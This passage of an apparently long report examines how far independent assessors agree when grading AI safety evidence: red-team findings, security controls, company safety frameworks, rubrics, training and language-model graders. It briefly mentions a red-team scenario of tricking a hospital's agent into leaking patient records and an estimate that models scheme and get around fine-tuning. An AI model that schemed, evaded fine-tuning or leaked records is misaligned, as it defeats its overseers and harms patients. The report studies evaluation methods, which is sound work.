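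*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, found much higher agreement. Eight people from universities and industry applied an AI version of CVSS to 25 threats, answering 21 questions about each. They did not calculate the scores or choose the severity grades, so they had less opportunity to pick answers that would produce a grade they already had in mind. The resulting grades matched in 92.3% of pairs.

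That figure is not corrected for chance. It would be high even if the answers differed a fair amount, as long as most of the threats fell well inside the same severity band. The eight people also graded threats that the researchers had already found and described. A second team might have listed different threats, just as the two engineers found different fallacies in the same safety cases.

Assessors can also mean different things by "severity". *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with systems that estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability or how urgently an organisation should act. Kappa between CVSS and each of the other systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.01. These systems could all be working as intended, because they measure different things. Similarly, two red-teamers may agree on all the facts of a finding but grade it differently, one "high"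 because the attack is easy and the other "low" because the harm is small.

Organisations that use the same scoring system may still apply it differently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how consistently organisations score vulnerabilities with identical descriptions. Oracle, which had many comparable entries, was consistent, but others had too few to support a firm conclusion. Like a GRADE review team, an organisation can be internally consistent and still score differently from others.

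### From single findings to a whole red-team report

Many red-team reports also give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the model misbehave. A person or an automatic classifier has to decide which attempts succeeded, so the rate still depends on judgment, even though it looks more objective than a severity grade. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that changing the classifier can shift the rate by nearly 30 percentage points.

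*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that success rates from different red-teaming exercises are comparable only if the exercises were designed to measure the same thing. Many were not meant to measure anything, because red-teamers often want only to show that a failure is possible, which takes only one good example.

Nobody appears to have published a study of how well independent assessors agree on a whole red-team report, and their agreement on single findings doesn't settle the question. If two assessors had a 92.3% chance of agreeing on each of 20 findings, independently of the others, they would agree on all 20 only about 20% of the time. Even when they disagreed on some findings, they could give the report the same overall grade, for instance if both based it on the worst finding. They could also agree on every finding but grade the report differently because only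 one of them considered three weeks of attacks a thorough test.

### Security controls

Assessors of AI systems also grade *controls*, protective measures such as scanning code for known vulnerabilities or limiting how many requests a user can send. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two people independently score 15 controls in each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM. Scores ran from 0, for a missing control, to 3, for the strongest version. For each control, the assessors could use only specified files from a fixed copy of the project.

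The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level in 29 (96.7%). Kappa is 0.41 unweighted, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Huang and colleagues published every score, so readers can check where the assessors agreed. They agreed on 11 controls for vLLM but only seven for KServe. Half of the matching scores were zeros, meaning the assessors found no sign of a control. In the 21 cases where at least one assessor found some sign, they agreed on the control's strength only nine times.

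Leniency explains little of the disagreement, since the two assessors' average scores were 0.93 and 1.03. They disagreed mainly when a project's documents described a control but no file showed it in operation. For example, a security policy may state that developers scan their code, while the project contains no settings that run the scan and block unsafe changes. One assessor may give credit for the policy, while the other may want to see the settings. The rubric allowed either approach, because it accepted both written policies and scanner settings as evidence of scanning. KServe's scanning received a 0 from one assessor and a 2 from the other, the only gap of two levels.

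Some of the disagreements look like consistent differences in the assessors' standards. One control was whether a project publishes checksums, which let users confirm that nobody has altered a download. The first assessor gave both projects a 1, and the second gave both a 0. The second assessor also scored both projects' plans for responding to security incidents one level higher than the first did. But the second assessor scored KServe higher and vLLM lower on scanning, which is harder to explain by a consistent difference in standards. With only two projects, any of these patterns could be chance.

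Where the evidence was still ambiguous after both assessors had reviewed it again, Huang and colleagues kept the lower score. They expect the remaining differences to have little effect on the final assessment, since nearly all were of one level. This may be too optimistic, because in seven of the 12 disagreements only one assessor gave a 0. Under the framework's rules, an attack gets the highest feasibility grade if any core protection against it is missing, so the step from 0 to 1 can matter more than any other.

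The same problem arises with AI risk reports, which often describe safeguards without giving readers any evidence to inspect. Two careful assessors could grade every safeguard in such a report differently if one trusts the descriptions and the other wants logs or test results.

Huang and colleagues' assessors worked from the same files, but ratings can also depend on the choice of evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents from dossiers, using panels of judges that appear to be AI models. When a different panel rated the same dossier, 13.2% of the ratings changed, compared with 25.1% when the dossier was also different. The two comparisons cover different numbers of agents, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the dossier's effect.

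More than half of the changes in the second comparison were to or from "unassessed", so excluding unrated items would have hidden most of the disagreement. Where both panels gave a rating, they agreed well (alpha = 0.81). They agreed less on whether the evidence allowed a rating (kappa = 0.57), which is close to the question of whether the evidence was sufficient.

### Company frameworks and safety indexes

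The broadest grades cover a company's policies or its safety work as a whole. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the best agreement data, because two members of its team independently score every item. The items are 100 yes-or-no questions about what each AI company discloses. The table gives the results from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

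| Edition | Companies | Scores | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 1,000 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 14 | 1,400 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 13 | 1,300 | 89.4% |

Kappa for the 2023 edition was 0.67. These are good results, but the questions are easier than judging sufficiency because scorers check only whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is reassuring. Even so, the two scorers in 2025 disagreed on about 11 of the 100 questions for a typical company.

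The scorers settled these disagreements by discussion and then let the companies respond. The responses raised the companies' totals by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of the increase may reflect information that the companies had not supplied before. Still, a company's published score depends partly on how persistent the company is, which the agreement rate between scorers doesn't measure.

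Stelling and colleagues graded companies' safety frameworks on a harder, seven-level scale. They concede that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always clear, and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about ambiguous passages. They also give firm promises more credit than discretionary ones, so an assessor has to decide how firm a phrase like "as appropriate" is.

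The team reported no measure of agreement, and its method would not have produced one because one researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably caught mistakes, but a reviewer who sees a score of 25% may accept it even if they would have chosen 50% independently. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a second team could grade the same frameworks without seeing those scores and then compare the results.

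Such a study would be especially useful for G42, an AI company whose framework came third. The researchers disclose that their employer, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped write that framework.

Stelling and colleagues' scores are probably easier to reproduce because they measure only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. But two teams could agree on every score and still disagree about whether any of the frameworks would keep risk acceptably low.

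According to Stelling and colleagues, Alaga and colleagues published a rubric in 2024 for grading safety frameworks, with seven criteria and grades from A to F, but did not apply it to any company.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves the most to its assessors' judgment. Seven experts graded nine companies in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, with each expert choosing the areas they knew best. They all received the same evidence and a description of each grade, but each decided how to weigh the evidence. Two experts could therefore agree on the facts about a company's governance but grade it differently because one gave more weight to whistleblower protections.

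The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts agree. Its account of the method doesn't include a measure of agreement either. A company's C could mean that every expert chose C, or that half chose B and half chose D. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping their grades consistent. Publishing the spread of grades without names would show how consistent they are.

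Averages near a grade boundary can also lead to inconsistent grades. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The index lists the company's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in the accompanying text.

Five companies appear in both this index and Stelling and colleagues' study. On safety frameworks alone, both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five. They differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, which Stelling and colleagues scored one percentage point apart. The two rankings therefore agree on nine of the ten pairs of companies, even though the index covers later versions of some frameworks.

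The two groups of assessors agree much less on how good the frameworks are than on how they rank. The institute's experts gave Anthropic's framework a B−, but Stelling and colleagues, who compared it with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave it only 34%. Someone choosing between companies could use either ranking, but a regulator setting a minimum standard would first have to decide whose scale to use.

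## What raises agreement?

Assessors can agree more closely by writing down what each grade means, practising on shared examples, or combining several people's judgments. Most tests of these methods come from medicine and staff appraisal, and many are small. Detailed written rules have the best support, but they mainly help people who use the same rules, so a team can become very consistent without agreeing any better with other teams.

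### Rubrics and anchors

A *rubric* is a set of written criteria for each grade. An *anchor* is an example or test that sets the boundary between two grades. Both help when assessors see the same problem but disagree about how serious it must be to lower a grade, as the 17 early GRADE judges did.

AI-written clinical notes often leave out things that came up in the consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to grade how much each omission mattered. Two successive models from one family first graded 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, without a rubric. They agreed on 66% of the details, but chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement, so kappa was only 0.18. Much of the disagreement came from 52 details that one model graded supporting, 37 of which the other graded critical.

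The researchers then wrote a rubric with examples for each grade, such as a missing drug allergy for "critical". The grader works through four steps in order:

1. If the next doctor to read the note would plausibly act differently because of the omission, it is critical.
2. If the omission removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is critical.
3. If it seriously weakens the note as a medical record, it is supporting.
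4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

Under this rubric, a grader who is torn between two grades chooses the lower one. Two models from different families used it to grade 683 details and reached a kappa of 0.66. They agreed on about 87% of the details, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Chance agreement was almost the same in both runs, so a change in how common each grade was doesn't explain the higher kappa.

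The rubric may not account for the whole difference between the two kappas, because the graders and the details also changed. In the first run, the researchers also matched details from separate lists by meaning, and some matches were imperfect. When they tried the rubric in that harder design, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, which is probably a fairer comparison with 0.18.

There is much less evidence from human graders. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, used the rubric to grade separate sets of findings, so their agreement with each other can't be calculated. They gave the same grade as the study in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one level away. In the other seven cases, the outside clinician always graded lower than the study and the author always graded higher, so the rubric may not have removed differences in leniency.

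The rubric also changed the grades. One family of models graded 51% of 472 details as critical without the rubric and 64% with it. We can't tell from the higher kappa which share is closer to the truth.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that a bad rubric can mislead good graders. They asked two experienced annotators to choose the better of two AI responses in 100 cases. The annotators chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, compared with 50% for guessing.

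These figures measure accuracy, but they also limit how much the annotators could have disagreed. If they averaged 92% correct, they made 16 errors between them, so they must have agreed on at least 84 of the 100 cases. With the Gemini rubrics, they could have agreed on as few as 22 cases, or on all 100 if they made the same 39 mistakes.

Sometimes one well-chosen threshold is enough to produce good agreement. In *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments* (Hartling, Hamm and Milne, 2012), reviewers graded 131 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Agreement was poor or fair on most items. For example, reviewers struggled to tell a "truly" representative group from a "somewhat" representative one. But they agreed well on whether a study had lasted long enough for the outcome to occur, because clinical experts had set a minimum length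 for each question in advance and the reviewers only had to check the study's length against it.

### Instructions and training

Medical reviewers use Cochrane's risk-of-bias tools to grade the flaws in individual studies. With the original 2008 tool, they grade each trial as low, unclear or high risk in several areas. One area is *allocation concealment*, which means whoever enrols a patient can't find out beforehand which treatment the patient will get.

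Hartling, Hamm and Milne also examined why reviewers disagreed when they used this tool on 154 trials. In most areas, the reviewers had found the same facts but interpreted the tool differently. In one case, four pairs of reviewers all recorded that patients knew which treatment they were getting but the people measuring the results did not. Two pairs graded this as low risk, one as unclear and one as high. An instruction covering this situation could have settled the disagreement, but more careful reading would not have, since the pairs already agreed on the facts.

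Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability*, tested such instructions in a small randomised trial. Four doctoral students with no experience of the tool attended the same one-hour lecture. Two then received only the published guidance. The other two received detailed rules adapted to trials of physical therapy for knee arthritis, practised on ten articles, and reviewed their grades with an expert after the fifth and tenth. Their training took about eight hours in total.

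All four students then graded 56 trials. Across the areas graded, weighted kappa ranged from 0 to 0.38 for the pair with minimal training and from 0.93 to 1 for the pair with full training. The difference is large, but each group had only one pair. The two trained students might have agreed closely even without the training, and grading more trials would not have ruled that out. The effect could well be smaller in a study with many pairs.

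Training improved agreement with experts less. Kappa between the students' consensus grades and those of two experienced reviewers ranged from 0.10 to 0.81 with minimal training and from 0.41 to 0.90 with full training. The improvement was statistically significant in only two areas. When grading whether the people measuring results knew who had received which treatment, the trained students agreed with each other perfectly, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41. They had evidently adopted a shared reading of the rules that differed from the experts', even though one of those experts had trained them.

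Experienced reviewers also need specific instructions. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes Cochrane's newer tool, which has several questions in each of five areas and algorithms that help turn the answers into grades. The algorithms can't help much if people answer the questions differently. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) had four people use the tool on 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, agreement on the overall grade was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.15).

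The team then wrote instructions for answering each question in that particular review. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and was 0.42 on the other 11. The small gain on the first five is a little worrying because the team had used those trials to develop the instructions, though a kappa based on five trials is very imprecise. The study had no comparison group, so the 0.42 may partly reflect practice or easier trials.

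Practising on the first five trials and writing the instructions took about 40 hours. The average time to grade a trial then fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. If the team counted time the same way in both figures, the time saved would make up for those 40 hours after about 19 trials. But some of the saving must have come from practice.

Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues, in *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, tested training with reviewers from six centres, using two tools for grading non-randomised studies. According to a summary by the GRADE Working Group (2021), the reviewers first worked from 53 pages of public guidance. They then received a shorter document written for their review topic and graded the same studies again after several weeks. On the study's scale, agreement on the overall grade for one tool rose from "poor" (an AC1 below 0.10)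 to "fair" (an AC1 between 0.21 and 0.40).

That is still low, and the reviewers may have remembered some of the studies. Agreement fell from "moderate" to "slight" in one area, whether researchers had classified the treatments correctly. New instructions can introduce ambiguities, so a team should check agreement again after adding them.

More general training has helped less. *Development and Evaluation of a Pedagogical Tool to Improve Understanding* (Fourcade, Boutron and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in which 78 people received a user's guide to a checklist for grading trials, and a random half also took an interactive online course. The course raised the rate of correct answers by only 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5.1 to 6.1. Most participants had already published a systematic review, so they may have had less to learn than da Costa's students. The guide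 alone may also have provided most of the benefit.

Only 46% of answers on allocation concealment were correct. Fourcade and colleagues think this was probably because reviewers define the term differently. Some accept any sealed envelope as adequate, while others require the report to state that the envelope was opaque. Examples won't make reviewers consistent if they keep using their own definitions, and more guidance won't help if they don't follow it. Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023) report in *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* that reviewers often misused RoB 2 despite detailed guidance, webinars and answers to common questions.

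These studies suggest that instructions for a particular kind of evidence raise agreement more than a general course does, although no study compared the two directly. A guide to grading tests of whether an AI model can evade monitoring would probably raise agreement more than a general guide to AI safety evidence.

### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists have tested a related method, *frame-of-reference training*, for managers who grade employees' performance. Trainees learn what performance at each level looks like, then practise until they grade to the same standard.

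Gorman, Jackson and colleagues describe a typical 45-minute training session in *Beyond rating accuracy*. The trainer reads out the definition of each scale and describes behaviour that deserves a high or low grade. Trainees watch a video of someone who does some things well and others badly, and grade the performance. They write their grades on a whiteboard and discuss the differences. The trainer then reveals the target grade and explains the reasons for it.

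Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined the results of many studies and concluded that the training method makes grades more accurate, though some measures of accuracy improve more than others. *Rater training*, which tried to separate the parts of the method, found that repeated practice grading improved accuracy even against a demanding comparison group, so reading about the grades may not be enough.

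In this research, "accurate" means close to experts' target grades. People who all move towards the same target will usually also agree more with each other, but most of these results don't measure agreement directly.

Gorman and colleagues combined four studies in which 471 students watched and graded videos of one weak and one strong manager. Training affected students' grades for the weak manager more than their grades for the strong one. This is encouraging for safety work, where missing weak evidence is usually the worse mistake. But the researchers could not meaningfully estimate reliability from only two managers.

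The method also depends on good target grades. In these studies, three trained graduate students graded the videos separately and then agreed on the targets. Psychologists have criticised such targets because experts often disagree and researchers define them in different ways.

AI safety has no accepted set of target grades. Trainers could use METR's published reviews as practice cases, since METR gives both grades and reasons. Assessors who trained on them would probably agree more, but they would learn METR's standards, including any mistakes in them. A better set would include cases that several organisations had graded independently, and would mark the disputed ones.

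### Averaging, discussion and Delphi rounds

When assessors still disagree after training, the simplest way to combine their judgments is to average their independent grades. Individual errors then partly cancel out, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, and the assessors don't have to meet. But averaging discards the reasons behind the grades.

Suppose five assessors grade a safety case from 1 to 4. Four of them give it a 3, and one gives it a 1 because she noticed that half the test logs are missing. The average is 2.6, but the median is 3, the same as if she had also given it a 3. If the five discuss the case first, she can point out the missing logs and the others may lower their grades. But if she is the most junior of the five, she may raise hers instead.

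*Delphi rounds* are meant to let assessors exchange reasons while reducing the influence of status. Each assessor grades alone and gives reasons. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the assessors grade again, usually for two or three rounds. The panel's result is often the median of the final grades.

| | Averaging | Discussion | Delphi rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the others learn of a flaw that one person noticed? | no | yes, if that person speaks up | yes, in writing |
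| Can a senior member sway the result? | no | yes | less easily |
| Does the panel have a record of independent grades? | yes | only if members write them down first | yes, from the first round |
| Main drawback | loses the reasons | can reward confidence over evidence | slow, and members may simply follow the majority |

The evidence doesn't clearly favour any one of the three. Discussion did not improve reliability in Mustafa and colleagues' GRADE study, but in Chung's study, groups of auditors agreed with each other more than individual auditors did. For safety evidence, it makes sense for assessors to record independent grades before exchanging reasons, because a missed flaw may matter more than a small difference in leniency.

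Panels also use the Delphi method to write criteria. The checklist in Fourcade and colleagues' trial came from a Delphi panel of 55 international experts, yet most people who used it got allocation concealment wrong. Experts can agree on the wording of a criterion that other people read in different ways.

### Why agreement within a team may not carry over to other teams

*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues, 2014) compared a trained panel's grades with those in 17 Cochrane reviews. The panel wrote its own decision rules, practised on ten trials and met regularly to compare grades. Pairs of panel members then graded 109 trials from those reviews without seeing the Cochrane reviewers' grades, and discussed each trial until they agreed.

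Before discussion, panel members agreed moderately well on the overall grade (kappa 0.55). The panel's consensus grades matched the Cochrane authors' grades hardly better than chance (kappa 0.02). In the most common disagreement, on 45 trials, the Cochrane authors graded the risk high and the panel graded it unclear.

For example, when grading allocation concealment, the panel accepted envelopes as adequate only if the report described them as numbered, opaque and sealed. With this rule, kappa was 0.79 between panel members but only 0.30 between the panel and the Cochrane authors. The rule made the panel members consistent, but the Cochrane authors had no reason to follow it. The two groups may also have sometimes graded different outcomes, because 12 of the 17 reviews did not clearly state which outcome their grades were about.

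*Testing the Risk of Bias tool showed low reliability between individual reviewers* (Hartling, Hamm and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas of 0.24 to 0.37 between two individual reviewers in most areas. Agreement was lower between the consensus ratings of reviewer pairs from four research centres, with a kappa of only 0.05 to 0.09 in several areas. The two comparisons used different numbers of trials and different versions of kappa, so the true drop may be smaller.

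A simple model shows why consensus can achieve so little. Suppose real differences between dossiers account for 0.50 of the variance in one person's grades, differences in how teams interpret the rules for particular dossiers account for 0.20, and individual judgment and error account for 0.30. Two members of the same team share the first two sources, so their grades correlate at 0.70, while people from different teams share only the first, so their grades correlate at 0.50.

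If two teammates discuss each dossier and the junior one always gives way, the team's grade is the senior member's grade, and agreement with other teams stays at 0.50. If discussion works as well as averaging, it halves the individual error variance to 0.15, and the correlation between two teams' consensus grades becomes 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15), or 0.59. Teams large enough to remove all individual error would reach only 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71, because the members of each team share one interpretation of the rules.

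Averaging the grades of two people from different teams halves both the variance between teams and the variance between individuals. Reliability is then 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.15), or 0.67. In this model, a developer hiring two reviewers would get a more reproducible grade from people at different organisations than from two colleagues.

Teams can also reduce the disagreement between them by using the same instructions. Jeyaraman and colleagues compared the consensus grades of two pairs of reviewers and found that the pairs agreed more on the overall grade after both had received the same training and guidance.

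### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether outsiders could trick its record-keeping agent into sending them patients' records. The developer hires people to attack the agent, and assessors must judge whether "red-teaming was adequate". The table shows one way to rewrite that criterion, using invented thresholds.

| Grade | What the red-team report must show |
|---|---|
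| 1, insufficient | anything that falls short of grade 2 |
| 2, weak | People from outside the development team attacked the version the hospital will use, with the same tools and permissions, and listed every method they tried. |
| 3, moderate | As for grade 2. The attackers also spent at least 80 hours, covered every route on a list the hospital had approved beforehand, and retested every fix without success. |
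| 4, strong | As for grade 3. The attackers also knew how the safeguards worked and found at least eight of ten weaknesses that the developer had secretly planted. |

Three contractors spend 100 hours attacking the right version, cover every route on the list, and find four ways to extract records. The developer fixes all four, but the contractors leave before they can retest the last fix. Under the original criterion, one assessor calls the red-teaming adequate because it was thorough and led to improvements, while another calls it inadequate because four successful attacks suggest that more weaknesses remain. Under the new criterion, both must give it a 2 because nobody retested the last fix.

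The rewrite specifies whether the developer's own staff may carry out the attacks, how long the exercise must last, and whether an untested fix counts. Assessors can check each of these points in the report.

The rubric only replaces other disputes with new ones. Assessors no longer have to decide whether the attackers tried enough kinds of attack, but the hospital has to decide which kinds belong on its list. This is an improvement because the hospital decides once, before anyone knows the results. Similarly, whoever writes the rubric has to justify requiring 80 hours rather than 40 or 400. Assessors may also disagree about whether a small software update creates a new version that needs fresh attacks.

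For grades 1 to 3, the rewrite rules out the second assessor's reason, although that reason may be the better one. Grade 4 partly restores it through the planted weaknesses. If the attackers find eight of the ten planted weaknesses, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones too. So if they have found four real weaknesses, there are probably five in total, one of them still undiscovered.

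As with capture–recapture, this holds only if the planted weaknesses are about as hard to find as the real ones. Two assessors could disagree about whether they are, but the developer could investigate this, for example by planting weaknesses that earlier red teams found in similar systems.

No version of the criterion determines whether the exercise will still be relevant next year, when attackers may have better tools, so the assessors would have to grade that separately.

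### Do tight rubrics only measure what is easy to check?

A rubric can raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easy one. In the hospital example, a developer could earn a 3 by paying for 80 hours of half-hearted attacks, and every assessor would agree on the grade. Meader and colleagues' GRADE checklist had a similar limit, because assessors agreed on facts they could look up but not on applicability.

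RubricBench includes an example of the damage a flawed rubric can do. A user asked for a program to translate every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this. The model-written rubric instead required particular software libraries and a complete solution. Graders who followed it carefully would agree with each other, but they would wrongly reject an honest response that covered a limited set of queries and accept one that falsely claimed to cover them all.

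Zhang and colleagues had another AI model score individual rules from model-written and human-written rubrics. It classed 13.7% of the model-written rules as strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human-written ones.

Hartling, Hamm and Milne tested whether risk-of-bias grades reflect actual bias. If badly run studies exaggerate the benefits of treatment, their results should differ from those of well-run studies. The researchers found no significant relationship between grades and results. On the scale for cohort studies, reviewers had agreed well on the follow-up item, but its grades were not significantly related to results either.

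This is only weak evidence that the grades are uninformative. Just one of the 154 trials had a low overall risk of bias, so there was little to compare the others with. Bias can also push results in either direction, and the researchers think the study was probably too small to detect a difference.

However, a precise rubric can still require assessors to use judgment. The first step in the rubric for clinical notes is to decide whether a competent doctor would act differently, which requires medical judgment, and agreement still rose. Many of the human-written rules in RubricBench also required annotators to recognise things the user had not stated, and those rubrics led to far more accurate choices.

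Rubric designers can test for gaps in their criteria by writing a dossier that meets every criterion for the top grade but has a serious flaw that experts would recognise. If assessors give it the top grade, the rubric is missing something important.

A separate group of assessors could give each dossier an overall grade without the rubric and explain their reasons. If several of them independently raise a concern that the rubric doesn't cover, it should be added as a criterion. The groups should be separate because people who did both tasks might work backwards from their overall grade to the rubric scores, as some users of the software vulnerability scoring system did.

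## Do language models make the grades more reproducible?

Language models could make grades more consistent, since they can grade a dossier in minutes and regrade it repeatedly. "Consistent" could mean that one model repeats its own grades, that different models agree, or that a model gives the same grades as human experts. A model that always repeats its own grades can still disagree with every other model and every expert.

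### One model, many runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls how much they vary. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality* (2025) tested eight models on a checklist of yes-or-no questions about how well systematic reviews were done. One model was more than 80% accurate on every question. When that model assessed the same reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the 27 questions never changed, and only 11% of the reviews showed any inconsistency.

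This kind of repeatability reflects the random noise in a model's grades, but it is weak evidence of their quality. Rerunning a model is like asking one person to grade a dossier again after forgetting the first attempt, and a person who misreads a rule once will probably misread it every time. An operator can also make the grades more repeatable by lowering the temperature, without making any of them more accurate. Reruns are still useful for separating an assessor's occasional slips from its consistent judgments, which studies of people can rarely do.

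Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built a Delphi panel entirely from 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters would hold in a template safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. As in an ordinary Delphi panel, each copy gave an estimate, received a summary of all the estimates, and then estimated again. The process stopped when the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the 50 estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

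The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds. Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times. On average, the panel's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they present as a benefit of the method.

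However, this only shows that one model can reproduce its own grades. The roles change the instructions but not what the model learned in training, and an average of 50 answers will usually be fairly stable whatever the question. The weighting also gives more weight to copies that keep their first answer, right or wrong.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better *calibrated* than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans had more recent information. But calibration alone is a weak test. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely.

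Nobody checked the panel's estimates for the defeaters themselves against human experts or later events. Some would be hard to check. For example, the panel gave "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" a probability of 69%, but it is unclear what would show that a statement about what *may* happen was false.

The estimates may also be too imprecise to support a release decision. Barrett and colleagues calculated that reaching 95% confidence in one small fragment of the safety case, which has seven components, would require about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). The panel could not reliably tell 99.3% from 95% unless its answers vary much less when they are close to 100%.

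Disagreement within the panel may be more useful than its average. On the Metaculus questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its answers were more spread out, although this fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). People could use a wide spread to identify which questions to examine themselves.

### Different models, the same safety case

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published arguments written in Goal Structuring Notation. Three were safety cases for a pump that delivers painkillers, a car's lane management system and part of a self-driving system. The fourth was about the security of a messaging server.

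The models graded each case on four criteria: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether it uses the notation correctly, whether it is complete and clear, and whether the premises are convincing enough to support the conclusion. Grades ran from 1 for a flawless case to 5 for a totally flawed one. Yu and colleagues tried three sets of instructions and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

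The models' average grades looked similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models agreed on individual cases about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of 12 comparisons.

These figures may make the disagreement look worse than it was. The four cases were all of middling quality, so there was little real difference between them for assessors to agree on, and this version of kappa counts even a one-point difference as complete disagreement. Yu and colleagues also told the models what grades 1 and 5 meant but not where 2 ended and 3 began. Anchors might have helped, as they seemed to when models graded omissions from clinical notes.

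One member of the team then rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The models' average scores ranged from 1.95 for DeepSeek-R1 to 2.53 for Gemini with step-by-step instructions and a worked example, and from 2.92 to 3.59 with only basic instructions. A colleague had helped write the rating guidelines, but only one person rated the full set, so another rater might have scored the reviews differently.

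DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini gave different reports on the painkiller pump's safety case, which used the label "G3" for two different claims. The claim that the developers had dealt with the risk of giving too much of the drug had no supporting evidence, but the claim about giving too little had some. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first claim lacked support, but Gemini wrongly reported that both claims lacked it.

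All four models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist and missed real ones, and Yu and colleagues concluded that people must still refine the reviews. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but even a much better model would need someone to define the difference between a 2 and a 3.

### Models and human GRADE assessors

Šuster and colleagues trained a system called EvidenceGRADEr to predict the GRADE ratings in Cochrane reviews. They scored it with *F1*, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect F1 is 1. The table compares the model with a simple rule that rates every body of evidence down. The rule's figures are calculated from the study's published counts.

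| Reason for rating down | F1 of the model | F1 of always rating down |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Imprecision | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Indirectness | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Publication bias | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Inconsistency | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The model's two best scores are barely better than the rule's, because Cochrane's assessors rated down most of the evidence in those two domains. The model improved on the rule much more for indirectness and publication bias, where its scores look poor. F1 depends on how common a problem is, so comparing scores between domains can be as misleading as comparing kappas between studies.

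For the overall grade, the model's F1 was about 0.5 on GRADE's four levels, and 0.74 when it only separated high or moderate evidence from low or very low. Even an ideal model could not match Cochrane's grades perfectly, because human assessors often disagree about GRADE ratings.

The model's input may also have contained clues to the grades. It included the reviews' abstracts and conclusions, and removing these hurt performance on the overall grade more than removing most other information. Reviewers often write these passages after grading the evidence, using phrases such as "probably reduces" for moderate certainty. The model could therefore have learned to predict the grades from this wording rather than from the evidence. When Šuster and colleagues removed all the text, F1 fell to 0.24 for indirectness and 0.19 for publication bias.

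Other researchers have automated only part of the process. *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* applies fixed rules to three GRADE domains, including indirectness. The rules take each study's indirectness rating as input, so they make it easier to reproduce how ratings are combined but don't determine whether each study applies to the question.

*AI-enabled GRADE* (2026) reports that the GRADE Working Group is developing an official automated tool, GRADErater. If many review teams adopt it, their grades will probably agree more closely, but teams that accept the same tool's suggestions have not judged the evidence independently.

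### Machine-generated defeaters

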